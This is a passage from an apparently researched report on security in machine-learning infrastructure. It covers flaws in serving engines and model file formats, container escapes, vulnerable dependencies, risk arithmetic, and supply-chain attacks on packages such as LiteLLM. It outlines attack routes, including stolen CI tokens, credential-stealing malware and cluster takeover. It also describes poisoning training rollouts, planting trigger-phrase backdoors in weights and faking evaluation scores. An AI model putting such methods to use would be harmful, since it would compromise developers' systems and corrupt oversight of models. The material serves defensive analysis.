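The NEAR AI breach came from a flaw in the serving software, not from a failure of confidential computing like TEE.fail or the metadata leaks on the H100. Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the machine, but the serving engine has to read the customer's request to answer it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the usual design, in which the model server runs inside the protected machine. An attacker who takes over that server can see the same data it does. Attestation wouldn't have warned the customer, because the flawed software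 was the approved software. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that NEAR AI told customers much the same and said it would examine its serving software as rigorously as the protected environment.

### Serving engines in training

Flaws in serving engines can also affect models that are still in training. In each round of reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a set of problems, another program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes a large share of the computing time, so developers often use a fast serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang for this step.

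The engine needs a new copy of the weights after each adjustment, so an attacker who controls the engine could steal a model that the developer has not released. The attacker could also change the answers before the training software receives them, so that the model learns from text it did not write. Small changes might be hard to notice among millions of samples.

An engine used for training needs functions that a public chatbot doesn't, such as replacing the weights without a restart. One of the flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July was in such a function, which could load weights from a Hugging Face repository. A malicious file in the repository could run code on the server. Developers can reduce the risk by isolating the training network, but an attacker already inside it can still exploit the flaw.

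### A flaw in PyTorch's safe loading mode

PyTorch offers a restricted way to load model files that accepts only approved types of object. This is safer than SGLang's list of forbidden functions, because an attacker can use any dangerous function that developers forget to forbid. If developers forget to approve a harmless type in PyTorch, files containing it fail to load.

PyTorch's documentation described the restricted mode as safe. In April 2025, OSV published *PyTorch* (2025), an advisory on CVE-2025-32434, in which Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. The flaw affected every version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, released that January, had fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default.

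The discovery mattered most to users who had turned on the restricted mode, because they thought it let them safely open files from strangers. Users who loaded files in the old unrestricted way were already exposed.

The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there is little sign that attackers have used it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, gave an estimated 1.2 per cent chance of exploitation and showed that CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

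Updating PyTorch protects only programs that use its restricted loading mode. SGLang's function for replacing weights could fall back to unrestricted loading, so a malicious file could still run code on a server with the latest version of PyTorch.

### The safetensors format

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid pickle. A safetensors file begins with a short JSON header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers, such as one layer's weights). The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, and the format contains no instructions for Python to run.

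The format also gave developers who cared little about security a reason to switch. According to EleutherAI's post, it loads about 100 times faster than pickle on a CPU and lets a program read only the part of a file it needs.

EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI ordered an outside audit of the Safetensors library and published the full report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023). Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits carried out the review from 20 to 24 March 2023. They had access to the source code and documentation, and they read the main library and its Python interface and tested both with automated tools.

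The reviewers reported ten findings. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the tenth.

One medium-severity finding was that the library accepted files with extra data at the end. An attacker could use this to make a single file that was valid in two formats, so that one program might read it as a harmless safetensors model and another as a different model with a hidden flaw. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made their PDF report double as a ZIP archive containing four example files.

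Another medium-severity finding was that the library calculated a tensor's size by multiplying the dimensions in the header, without checking whether the result was too large for the computer to store. A number that is too large wraps round to a smaller one, so a false size could pass the library's checks. The program would then crash when it used the tensor. The library is written in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to read outside the permitted memory. In C, the same mistake could have let the program read other data.

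The header caused a subtler problem because JSON's rules don't clearly define how a program should handle a name that appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, Python's standard JSON reader kept the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language used the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. The auditors recommended describing the format precisely and, in the long term, replacing JSON.

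The auditors rated memory safety as strong but arithmetic, data checks and documentation as weak. The project's tests ran more than 87 per cent of the main library's lines, but few tests used malicious files.

A month later, Trail of Bits checked the changes and considered nine of the ten findings resolved. Hugging Face had first banned empty tensors, as the auditors recommended, but lifted the ban because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. Some of the nine findings were resolved only with warnings or explanations. For example, the library still accepts values such as infinity, but the documentation now mentions this.

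This is a good example of a public, independent audit, though a small one. Two person-weeks is reasonable for a library with a narrow purpose but would not be enough for PyTorch.

### What safetensors leaves unprotected

The claim in EleutherAI's post that the audit found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code is true of the library, but the auditors did find a way to run code through a script in the same repository that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened the PyTorch file without using PyTorch's restricted mode. The auditors warned that if Hugging Face used the script on its own servers, an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code there during conversion. They didn't know whether Hugging Face did this, so they didn't rate the flaw's severity. The project resolved the finding by adding a warning and asking users to confirm before the script runs.

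In February 2024, HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models, disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's automatic conversion service. *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) says the flaw affected everyone who hosted a converted model on the site. Here, "affected" means that these models were at risk, not that anyone had tampered with them. The flaw confirms that the auditors were right to worry about conversion, since someone has to open an old pickle file to convert it.

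A model's repository can also contain Python code that describes how to run the model. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only after the user agrees. In July 2026, the security company Zafran reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository's code run without the user's agreement. An attacker could exploit these flaws even if the repository stored its weights as safetensors. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

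Safetensors also does not protect against malicious weights. An attacker can train a model to behave badly in response to a certain phrase and save it in a valid file. The format does not include a publisher's signature, so users cannot tell from the file alone whether the weights come from the developer named on the download page.

### Escaping from a container

Cloud providers let customers run their own code, so they rely on containers or virtual machines to isolate that code from the host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit works on both sides of this boundary because it has full privileges on the host but handles files and settings from the customer's image.

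The security company Wiz found two serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked part of a container image and used it a moment later. A crafted image could change that part in between and gain access to the host's files. The access was read-only, but it included the socket through which administrators control containers. An attacker could use this socket to start a new container with full rights on the host. NVIDIA's September 2024 fix was incomplete, so the company issued another in February 2025 under a separate CVE.

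In CVE-2025-23266, which Nanos and colleagues exploited at several GPU providers, the toolkit accepted an environment variable from the customer's image that can make the operating system load an extra library into a program. The flaw did not depend on timing.

Ordinary containers have similar flaws. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a way to escape from a container through a flaw in runc, the program that starts most Linux containers. The toolkit works with runc, so the operator of a GPU server has to track flaws in both. Putting each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine limits the damage from a flaw in either.

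### Monitoring and evaluation tools

Developers often run monitoring tools on private networks and share them with colleagues, which may explain why many of these tools have weak access controls. MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker, does not require a password unless the operator turns authentication on. In 2023, a flaw listed as CVE-2023-1177 let anyone who could reach an MLflow server read files on it, which can include the keys to a company's cloud storage, where it may keep its models and training data. Version 2.2.1 fixed the flaw, but anyone on the network can still see the experiments on a server that has no password.

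TensorBoard draws charts of a training run and has no login. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If researchers open it to the network to share their charts, anyone on that network can see them. Restricting a tool to local connections isn't a complete defence. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading Python jobs across machines. The flaw lets a malicious website reach Ray on a developer's own computer.

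Jupyter notebooks let researchers write and run code in a web browser. A notebook server requires a secret token by default, though users can turn this off. Anyone with access can run code without exploiting a flaw, because the server is designed to run code.

Gateways record an organisation's use of different models and what it costs, and hold the API keys for those models. In October 2026, the security company Check Point reported two flaws in the open-source gateway LiteLLM. One gave users with few rights access to administrator functions, which let them read files, replace the administrator's credentials and run their own software. The other could send the organisation's keys to a server the attacker controlled. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that version 1.83.9 fixed both. Check Point called them a "well understood class" of error, a description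 that fits most of the flaws in this software.

To check whether a model can program, an evaluation harness usually has to run the code that the model writes. That code may delete files or contact other machines, by accident or otherwise, a risk that ordinary test software mostly lacks. OpenAI therefore disabled the line that runs the model's code in HumanEval, an early programming test, and users had to enable it themselves. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness asks users to confirm that they want to run unsafe code. These precautions warn users about the risk but don't isolate the code.

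An attacker who can change the records of a training run may be able to do harm without changing the model. Developers compare error curves to decide which settings to keep, so a false curve could make them discard a good method or waste weeks of GPU time on a bad one. A false alarm could make them stop a healthy run. Falsified evaluation scores could hide damage to a model or make its dangerous capabilities look weaker than they are, and a developer who uses those scores to choose safeguards could then release the model with too few. Repeating the evaluation on a separate machine, with a trusted copy of the weights, would probably reveal the fraud, but someone would need a reason to repeat it.

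At least one such tool has had a public audit. Hugging Face hired Trail of Bits to examine version 5 of Gradio, a library for putting a model behind a simple web page so that others can try it. *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (Trail of Bits, 2024) links to the full report. The Gradio team responded with safer default settings, which also protect users who never read security advice.

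### Who finds the flaws and how quickly projects fix them

Many of these findings come from companies that sell security products. Oligo's post on ShadowMQ ends with an explanation of how its own software would detect the attack. Such companies have an incentive to examine popular projects and emphasise the worst outcome. The flaws are still real. Meta, NVIDIA and Modular all changed their code after hearing from Oligo, and independent reporters found more flaws of the same kind in SGLang.

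A list of published flaws can't show how common such flaws are. A company that examines ten programs and finds a serious flaw in one will usually write only about that one. To estimate a rate, reviewers would have to choose projects at random and publish their results even when they found nothing.

AI systems have begun to help with this work. Miller describes a "recent wave of AI-assisted exploits and research" aimed at companies that serve models. It is unclear how many of the flaws in SGLang or PyTorch were found with AI help, because CERT/CC's notices credit the people who reported the flaws but don't mention the tools they used. Google's review of Intel TDX is a better-documented case of AI assistance, but it examined firmware.

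Pickle flaws should be relatively easy for AI tools to find, because a reviewer can search for a handful of functions and then check whether outside data can reach them. AI tools can also add new flaws. Oligo warns that code-generating models repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, so a model trained on many programs that unpickle network messages may generate code that does the same.

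Some projects keep up with the reports. PyTorch had a fixed version almost three months before the advisory on its restricted mode appeared, and LiteLLM had a fix ready when the press reported its flaws. SGLang, however, had no patch for any of the seven flaws that CERT/CC published in July 2026. If AI makes flaws easier to find, projects like SGLang will fall further behind unless their maintainers also get help fixing those flaws.

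A fix also has to reach the people who run the software. Check Point warns that other platforms and internal tools often contain LiteLLM, so an organisation may be running a vulnerable copy that its administrators never installed themselves.

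## Measurements of dependencies and their known vulnerabilities

Reviewers have read the code of only a few of the packages in a typical machine learning environment. To cover more of them, researchers record which package versions projects use and look these up in databases of known vulnerabilities. This takes much less work than reading code, but it misses flaws that nobody has reported and includes some that no attacker could exploit.

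### Dependencies of 52 language models

Liu and colleagues found 482 packages in the code of 52 open-source language models. They chose most of the models from an academic review of 395 papers and added seven through web searches. A database run by the security company Snyk listed 890 vulnerabilities in the packages.

The researchers then checked the projects' dependency files, which list the packages and versions each project needs. Of 33 repositories with such a file, 25 (75.8 per cent) listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The percentage is approximate because the paper elsewhere gives the number of repositories with these files as only 30.

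A repository counts as vulnerable if it has even one vulnerable entry, and the files had about 12 entries on average. Of the individual entries, 23.2 per cent were vulnerable, as were 19.8 per cent of those that specified an exact version. The listed dependencies of StarCoder, a model that writes code, included version 4.28.1 of transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, although that version had a known flaw.

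Other entries accept a range of versions. Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, and 28.5 per cent of the ranges did. But the installer normally fetches the newest version a range allows, so someone who installed these packages today might get a fixed version.

Nine of the 52 repositories (17.3 per cent) had accepted a pull request (a proposed code change) that dealt with a vulnerability. These nine had accepted 100 such requests in total, 79 of which updated a package. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days.

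These figures may reflect abandoned research code more than working systems. The repositories date from 2021 on average, and researchers often publish code with a paper and then stop maintaining it. A company that trains models today would probably not install its packages from a file written in 2021.

### Comparison with Python packages in general

Liu and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, who examined vulnerabilities in 698 Python packages of all kinds.

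| Measure | Packages used by language models | Python packages in general |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities studied | 890 | 1,396 |
| Median time until disclosure | 56.2 months | 39 months |
| Medium severity | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| High severity | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Fixed only after disclosure | 28.0% | 40.9% |

The packages used by language models look worse on disclosure time and severity, but better on fixes. Their maintainers had already fixed 68.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities by the time of public disclosure, and the median delay for those fixed later was 25 days.

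TensorFlow (Google's machine learning framework), Django (a framework for websites) and Ansible (a tool for configuring servers) account for 71 per cent of the 890 vulnerabilities. TensorFlow had 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021. The results therefore describe TensorFlow better than they describe PyTorch, which more than three-quarters of the repositories used.

TensorFlow may also explain much of the difference in disclosure times. Liu and colleagues measured disclosure time from the release of the earliest affected version, but vulnerability databases often list every version before the fix as affected, even if nobody has checked when the flaw first appeared. TensorFlow came out in November 2015, so a flaw disclosed in May 2021 could seem 66 months old even if it first appeared in 2020. The earlier study may have the same problem, but its vulnerabilities were spread more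 evenly across packages, so the age of any one package had less influence on the median.

The 17-month difference is therefore weak evidence that flaws in machine learning packages stay hidden longer. A fairer test would compare packages of similar age and popularity over the same years and limit how much any one package could affect the result.

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) provides a baseline for vulnerable dependencies on PyPI. It compared the direct and transitive dependencies of 378,573 packages with 67 CVEs. Of these packages, 4,655 (1.2 per cent) cannot be installed without a vulnerable version of another package. A further 141,044 (37 per cent) allow a vulnerable version but also accept a safe one.

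Liu and colleagues found a much higher figure, 75.8 per cent, but they checked for 890 vulnerabilities instead of 67 and counted projects that allow a vulnerable version as well as those that require one. Mahon and colleagues also couldn't work out the dependencies of almost 39 per cent of the packages they tried. Neither study shows whether a machine learning project is more likely to install a vulnerable package than a similar project in another field.

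### How far one vulnerable package can spread

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the dependencies among packages related to language models. They searched PyPI and npm, the main index for JavaScript packages, for terms such as "GPT" and "Chatbot", and found 54,393 packages. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to select the relevant packages based on their descriptions and reviewed unclear cases themselves. In a random sample of 270 packages, 94.8 per cent of the classifications were correct.

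The resulting graph has 13,486 packages and 28,704 links, where each link means that one package needs another. About 99.3 per cent of the packages have fewer than five others that depend on them directly. But 1,891 packages depend directly on openai (which connects programs to OpenAI's models), 1,864 on pandas (a library for working with tables of data), and 1,043 on transformers.

The researchers also divided the graph into 2,571 dependency trees. Each tree consists of a package that depends on no other package in the graph, plus every package that depends on it directly or indirectly. Half of the trees contain only two packages, while the largest contains 5,205. The 100 largest trees include about 77 per cent of the packages.

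Hu and colleagues then added 180 known vulnerabilities and counted the packages that depend on the vulnerable ones. On average, a vulnerability affected 8.3 packages in the first layer of the tree, 142.1 in the second and 237.8 in the third. The medians were only 3, 5 and 31, so a few widely used packages account for most of the spread.

Hu and colleagues' main example is CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in how versions of transformers before 4.36.0 load saved objects. They traced it to 1,336 other packages, about a tenth of the dependency graph. This is an upper limit on the number at risk because, as they acknowledge, a flaw affects another package only if that package uses the vulnerable code. Packages that accept newer versions of transformers can also avoid the flaw by updating.

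The number of known vulnerabilities in the graph rose from zero in early 2023 to 159 in February 2025. The increase may reflect more searching rather than worse code, since 148 of the 180 vulnerabilities in the study came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

Python packages in general also depend heavily on a few popular ones. Mahon and colleagues counted about 48 million entries in the dependency trees they examined, but only 57,767 different packages. Of the packages that allow a vulnerable version of a dependency, 71 per cent allow a vulnerable version of urllib3, which handles web requests. A flaw in a popular package can therefore affect many projects, both inside and outside machine learning.

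### The gap between listed and exploitable vulnerabilities

An attacker can exploit a listed vulnerability only if the installer fetched the affected version, the installed copy contains the flaw, the program runs the vulnerable code, and the attacker can supply the input that triggers it.

According to NVIDIA's *Software Component Versions*, release 25.11 of the NeMo Framework container for training language models includes vLLM 0.10.1.1. That version of vLLM still contains the old engine with the ShadowMQ flaw, so a scanner could reasonably report the container as vulnerable. But the engine is off by default, and the flaw is mainly useful to an attacker who already controls one of the machines.

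Vulnerability scanners sometimes report flaws that someone has already fixed. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) examines Python packages that contain copies of libraries written in other languages, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers often take these copies from a Linux distribution, whose maintainers may fix flaws without changing the library's main version number. For example, Debian 9's maintainers have fixed 25 CVEs in OpenSSL 1.1.0l since its original release without changing that number, so a scanner that checks only the main version number would still report all 25.

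The researchers built a tool that identifies where each copy came from. Packaging changes some of a library's metadata but not its executable code, so the tool calculates a hash of that code and looks for a match among past Linux packages. If it finds none, it treats the library as built from the original source and reads the version from the library itself. In their tests, every vulnerability the tool reported was real, and it found 99.5 per cent of those present. With the best of four existing methods, 32.9 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were real.

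A search of the 100,000 most popular Python packages for ten vulnerabilities in such libraries found 39 packages that contained a vulnerable copy and another 312 whose code could reach a vulnerable function through their dependencies. Maintainers have since fixed 54 of the cases. Code that can reach a vulnerable function is better evidence of risk than a version number, though an attacker would still need a way to get harmful input to the function.

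How serious a flaw is also depends on how people use the software. The most common type in Liu and colleagues' data, with 262 of the 890 vulnerabilities, was denial of service, which lets an attacker crash a program or make it unavailable. A crash is serious for a public chatbot, but an outsider may have no way to cause one in a training job that reads only the developer's own files. Snyk classified 29 of the vulnerabilities as arbitrary code execution, although some of the memory errors it listed separately could also let an attacker run code.

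In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged for problems such as unsafe pickle files. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1 per cent) in public code on GitHub. The other models may be used in private code, but any that nobody loads pose little risk.

The flagged names appeared in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories, though many of the flagged models may never harm anyone. To study how developers used the models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files in 817 repositories. The common coding patterns they identified included no checks of where a model came from and no attempts to remove harmful content. They also found that developers often relied on unsafe default settings or turned protections off.

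Lists of vulnerabilities can also make software look safer than it is. Some scanners do not check the libraries inside Python packages. Only about 2 per cent of the packages that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied contain such libraries, but 28 per cent of packages on PyPI depend on them, directly or indirectly. Scanners also miss copied code, as with ShadowMQ.

### How many packages an environment installs

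A project's dependency file usually lists only the packages its developers chose, so it doesn't reliably show how many packages they install. A lock file is more useful because it records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies.

The lock file for version 0.2.2rc1 of Meta's Llama Stack lists about 57 packages without distinguishing direct from transitive dependencies. This version is too old to show what a current installation contains.

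NVIDIA lists 15 main components for the NeMo 25.11 training container, including PyTorch, vLLM and CUDA, but such a container holds many more packages. NVIDIA's *Package Index*, which lists the contents of one of its containers, has 42 Python packages alphabetically between "lark" and "nvtx" alone. They include Jupyter notebooks, audio tools and libraries for drawing charts. For a 2026 environment, a search found no complete count that separates direct from transitive dependencies.

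Mahon and colleagues found that Python packages in general have an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The second figure counts a package each time it appears in the dependency tree, so the number of packages installed is lower. Transitive dependencies matter for security because developers may not know they have them. When a package required a vulnerable version of another, the vulnerable package was on average 4.1 levels down the tree.

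### The chance that an attacker compromises a package

Even a package with no known vulnerabilities can become dangerous if an attacker publishes a malicious version, as in the LiteLLM compromises. A simple calculation shows how this risk grows with the number of packages. Suppose an environment has 200 packages, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that a given package stays safe is 0.999, so the chance that all 200 do is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 82 per cent. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

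1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent is assumed, not measured. Attackers don't choose packages at random, so the real chance probably varies widely between packages. A popular package is a more attractive target, but its maintainers may also protect it better.

The calculation also assumes that packages are independent, although one account often publishes several. PyPI's *svcnvidia-nemo-ci* page lists 13 projects under one NVIDIA account, including megatron-core, a library for training large models. An attacker who took over that account might be able to publish malicious versions of all 13.

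*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) suggests counting the accounts that publish an environment's packages, because an attacker who takes over any of these accounts could insert code. If 100 accounts each published two of an environment's 200 packages, and each account had a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be 9.5 per cent. If one account published all 200, the chance would be only 0.1 per cent, but a compromise would affect every package. The expected number of compromised packages would be 0.2 a year in both cases.

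A package can also have several maintainers, each with an account that can publish new versions. If 300 accounts could publish the 200 packages, the chance that at least one was compromised would rise to 26 per cent.

The calculation so far assumes that the developer installs every malicious version. A developer who pins versions keeps using the same ones until they update, so they can miss a malicious version that is published and removed between updates. Suppose the developer updates all packages once a month, and a malicious version stays on PyPI for two days. The chance that an update falls within those two days is about 6.6 per cent. This reduces the yearly risk for the 200 packages from 18 to about 1.3 per cent.

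| Packages and accounts | Updates | Time the malicious version stays online | Yearly chance of installing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent packages | Immediate | Any | 18% |
| 100 accounts with two packages each | Immediate | Any | 9.5% |
| 200 independent packages | Monthly | Two days | 1.3% |
| 200 independent packages | Every three months | Two days | 0.4% |
| 200 independent packages | Monthly | Two months | 18% |

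Pinning therefore helps most when someone discovers the attack quickly. If a malicious version stays online for two months, a developer who pins dependencies but updates them every month will still install it. If the developer then stops updating, pinning will keep the malicious version in place after PyPI has removed it.

Some machine learning projects already pin their packages. NVIDIA's *Build and Dependency* guide for Megatron-Bridge, a library for training language models, tells developers to save exact versions in a lock file. It also says that adding a required package "needs strong justification" because it affects everyone who uses the library.

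A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until the developer updates it. In Liu and colleagues' sample, almost a fifth of the entries that specified an exact version specified one with a known vulnerability. Updating every three months instead of every month lowers the chance of installing a short-lived malicious version from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent in this example, but it can leave a known flaw in place two months longer.

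## Attacks on machine learning packages and clusters since 2022

Real attacks show how attackers get into packages and clusters and what they do there, but the attacks are too few and too unevenly reported to replace the assumed 0.1 per cent chance of compromise with a measured rate.

### Early cases

In December 2022, a malicious package called torchtriton got into PyTorch's nightly builds. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker could claim it without a stolen password or a flaw in PyTorch's code. The attack only put people at risk if they installed a nightly build on Linux during a period of about five days. PyTorch then renamed its own package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so nobody else could claim the new name.

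In December 2024, an attacker breached the release pipeline of Ultralytics, whose software trains image-recognition models. The pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* attributes the breach to script injection. A workflow inserted text from an outsider's proposed change into a command without checking it, which let the outsider add their own commands. The pipeline then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner, although the public source code was clean. The attacker later uploaded two more with a PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

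The ShadowRay campaigns exploited Ray, software that spreads jobs across machines. Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control interface, so the attackers didn't have to alter any package. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using this weakness since September 2023 to take over clusters that were open to the internet. They mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs and collected passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used captured clusters to search for others to attack.

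Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputes the CVE assigned to Ray's lack of a login. It says that Ray exists to run the code people send it, and that operators should use it only on a trusted network. PyTorch's developers say much the same about unauthenticated messages between training machines. The design is reasonable for a private cluster. But the second campaign came more than a year after the first had made the danger public, so many operators evidently missed or ignored the warnings.

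### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

Attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026, by two different routes.

The first attack began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities and is not specific to AI. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used Aqua's automated account to publish a poisoned version. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. Projects that specified an older version by its label could therefore get the poisoned code.

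LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its release pipeline without specifying a version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the pipeline shared one environment. That environment contained, as fixed values, the credentials for publishing to PyPI and to Docker registries, which store container images. The poisoned scanner could therefore read them while it ran.

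Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code to scan it, but it didn't need the publishing token. LiteLLM could probably have prevented the token's theft by pinning Trivy to a verified copy or by running the scan in a separate environment without the token.

On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen token to upload version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public repository, and the pipeline never built it.

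In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026) warned of this on a security mailing list that day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*.

The malware collected SSH keys (which give access to other machines), database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and users' command histories. It also requested access tokens from the cloud provider's internal services and tried to retrieve secrets stored with Amazon, according to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). It then installed a background program called "System Telemetry Service", which contacted the attackers' server for further instructions. Deleting LiteLLM would not have removed this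 program.

One infected machine could also endanger a whole cluster. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, researchers at the security company Endor Labs found that the malware tried to use Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, to start containers with full privileges on every machine in the cluster.

The malware was discovered by accident when the package crashed inside a code editor and Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced the problem to the two versions, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*.

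Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces TeamPCP's campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages on npm, then to KICS, another security scanner, and then to LiteLLM. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes a description of the method as a cycle in which malware in one developer tool steals credentials from the developers of other tools, and the group uses those credentials to poison the next tool.

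### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while other accounts say up to three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

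PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is more reliable than the figure of 40 minutes, because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. It also fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions, and they downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute over 152 minutes, but almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, which is well above the normal rate for the whole project.

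PyPI estimates from these numbers that 40 to 50 per cent of installs fetched the newest version rather than a pinned one. LiteLLM's official Docker image installed pinned versions of its dependencies, so its users were not affected.

### Confirmed victims and larger estimates

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to AI developers, was the first company to confirm a breach through LiteLLM, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Mercor told reporters that it was one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*), but an attacked company is not well placed to know how many others were affected.

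An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), adds that the breach exposed information about AI training and that Meta stopped working with Mercor. If so, the attackers learned something about how AI companies train their models without breaking into those companies.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A single stored password or address could put a domain in such an archive, so the count doesn't mean that attackers entered 2,488 companies' systems.

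A second AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded. PyPI can't count installations from the cached copies some companies keep, but the figure deserves little weight without an explanation of the method.

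Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August. The police estimate that the group's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). These figures cover all of the group's targets, and LiteLLM's share is unknown.

### Trusted publishing and build provenance

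The token that the attackers stole in March let anyone who had it upload a new version of LiteLLM from any computer until someone revoked the token.

Trusted publishing replaces this token with a check on where the upload comes from. Maintainers first tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, the service that hosts it, such as GitHub, issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity. PyPI compares the statement with the registered details and, if they match, issues a token that expires within minutes. Malware in another part of the pipeline then has no permanent token to steal.

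Build provenance is a signed record of which pipeline built a package and from which source. If LiteLLM had attached such a record to every earlier release, version 1.82.7 would have stood out in March because it had none. But the record protects only users who check it or whose installer checks it for them.

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, separated the steps of its pipeline, began signing its Docker images and hired the security company Veria Labs to audit its gateway. It also moved releases to a private repository and let only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to confirm that a release came from LiteLLM even if someone stole its publishing credentials again.

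### The October attack

The second attack began in May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what followed, based on the company's investigation.

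On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that LiteLLM's agents used to propose code changes. Proposing changes requires only limited rights, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's rights. The attacker used it to run workflows that sent out the tokens of two more engineers, and deleted the records of those runs within minutes.

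The attacker returned on 21 October, overrode the protections on the release pipeline and made it build from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike they controlled, instead of LiteLLM's own repository, BerriAI/litellm.

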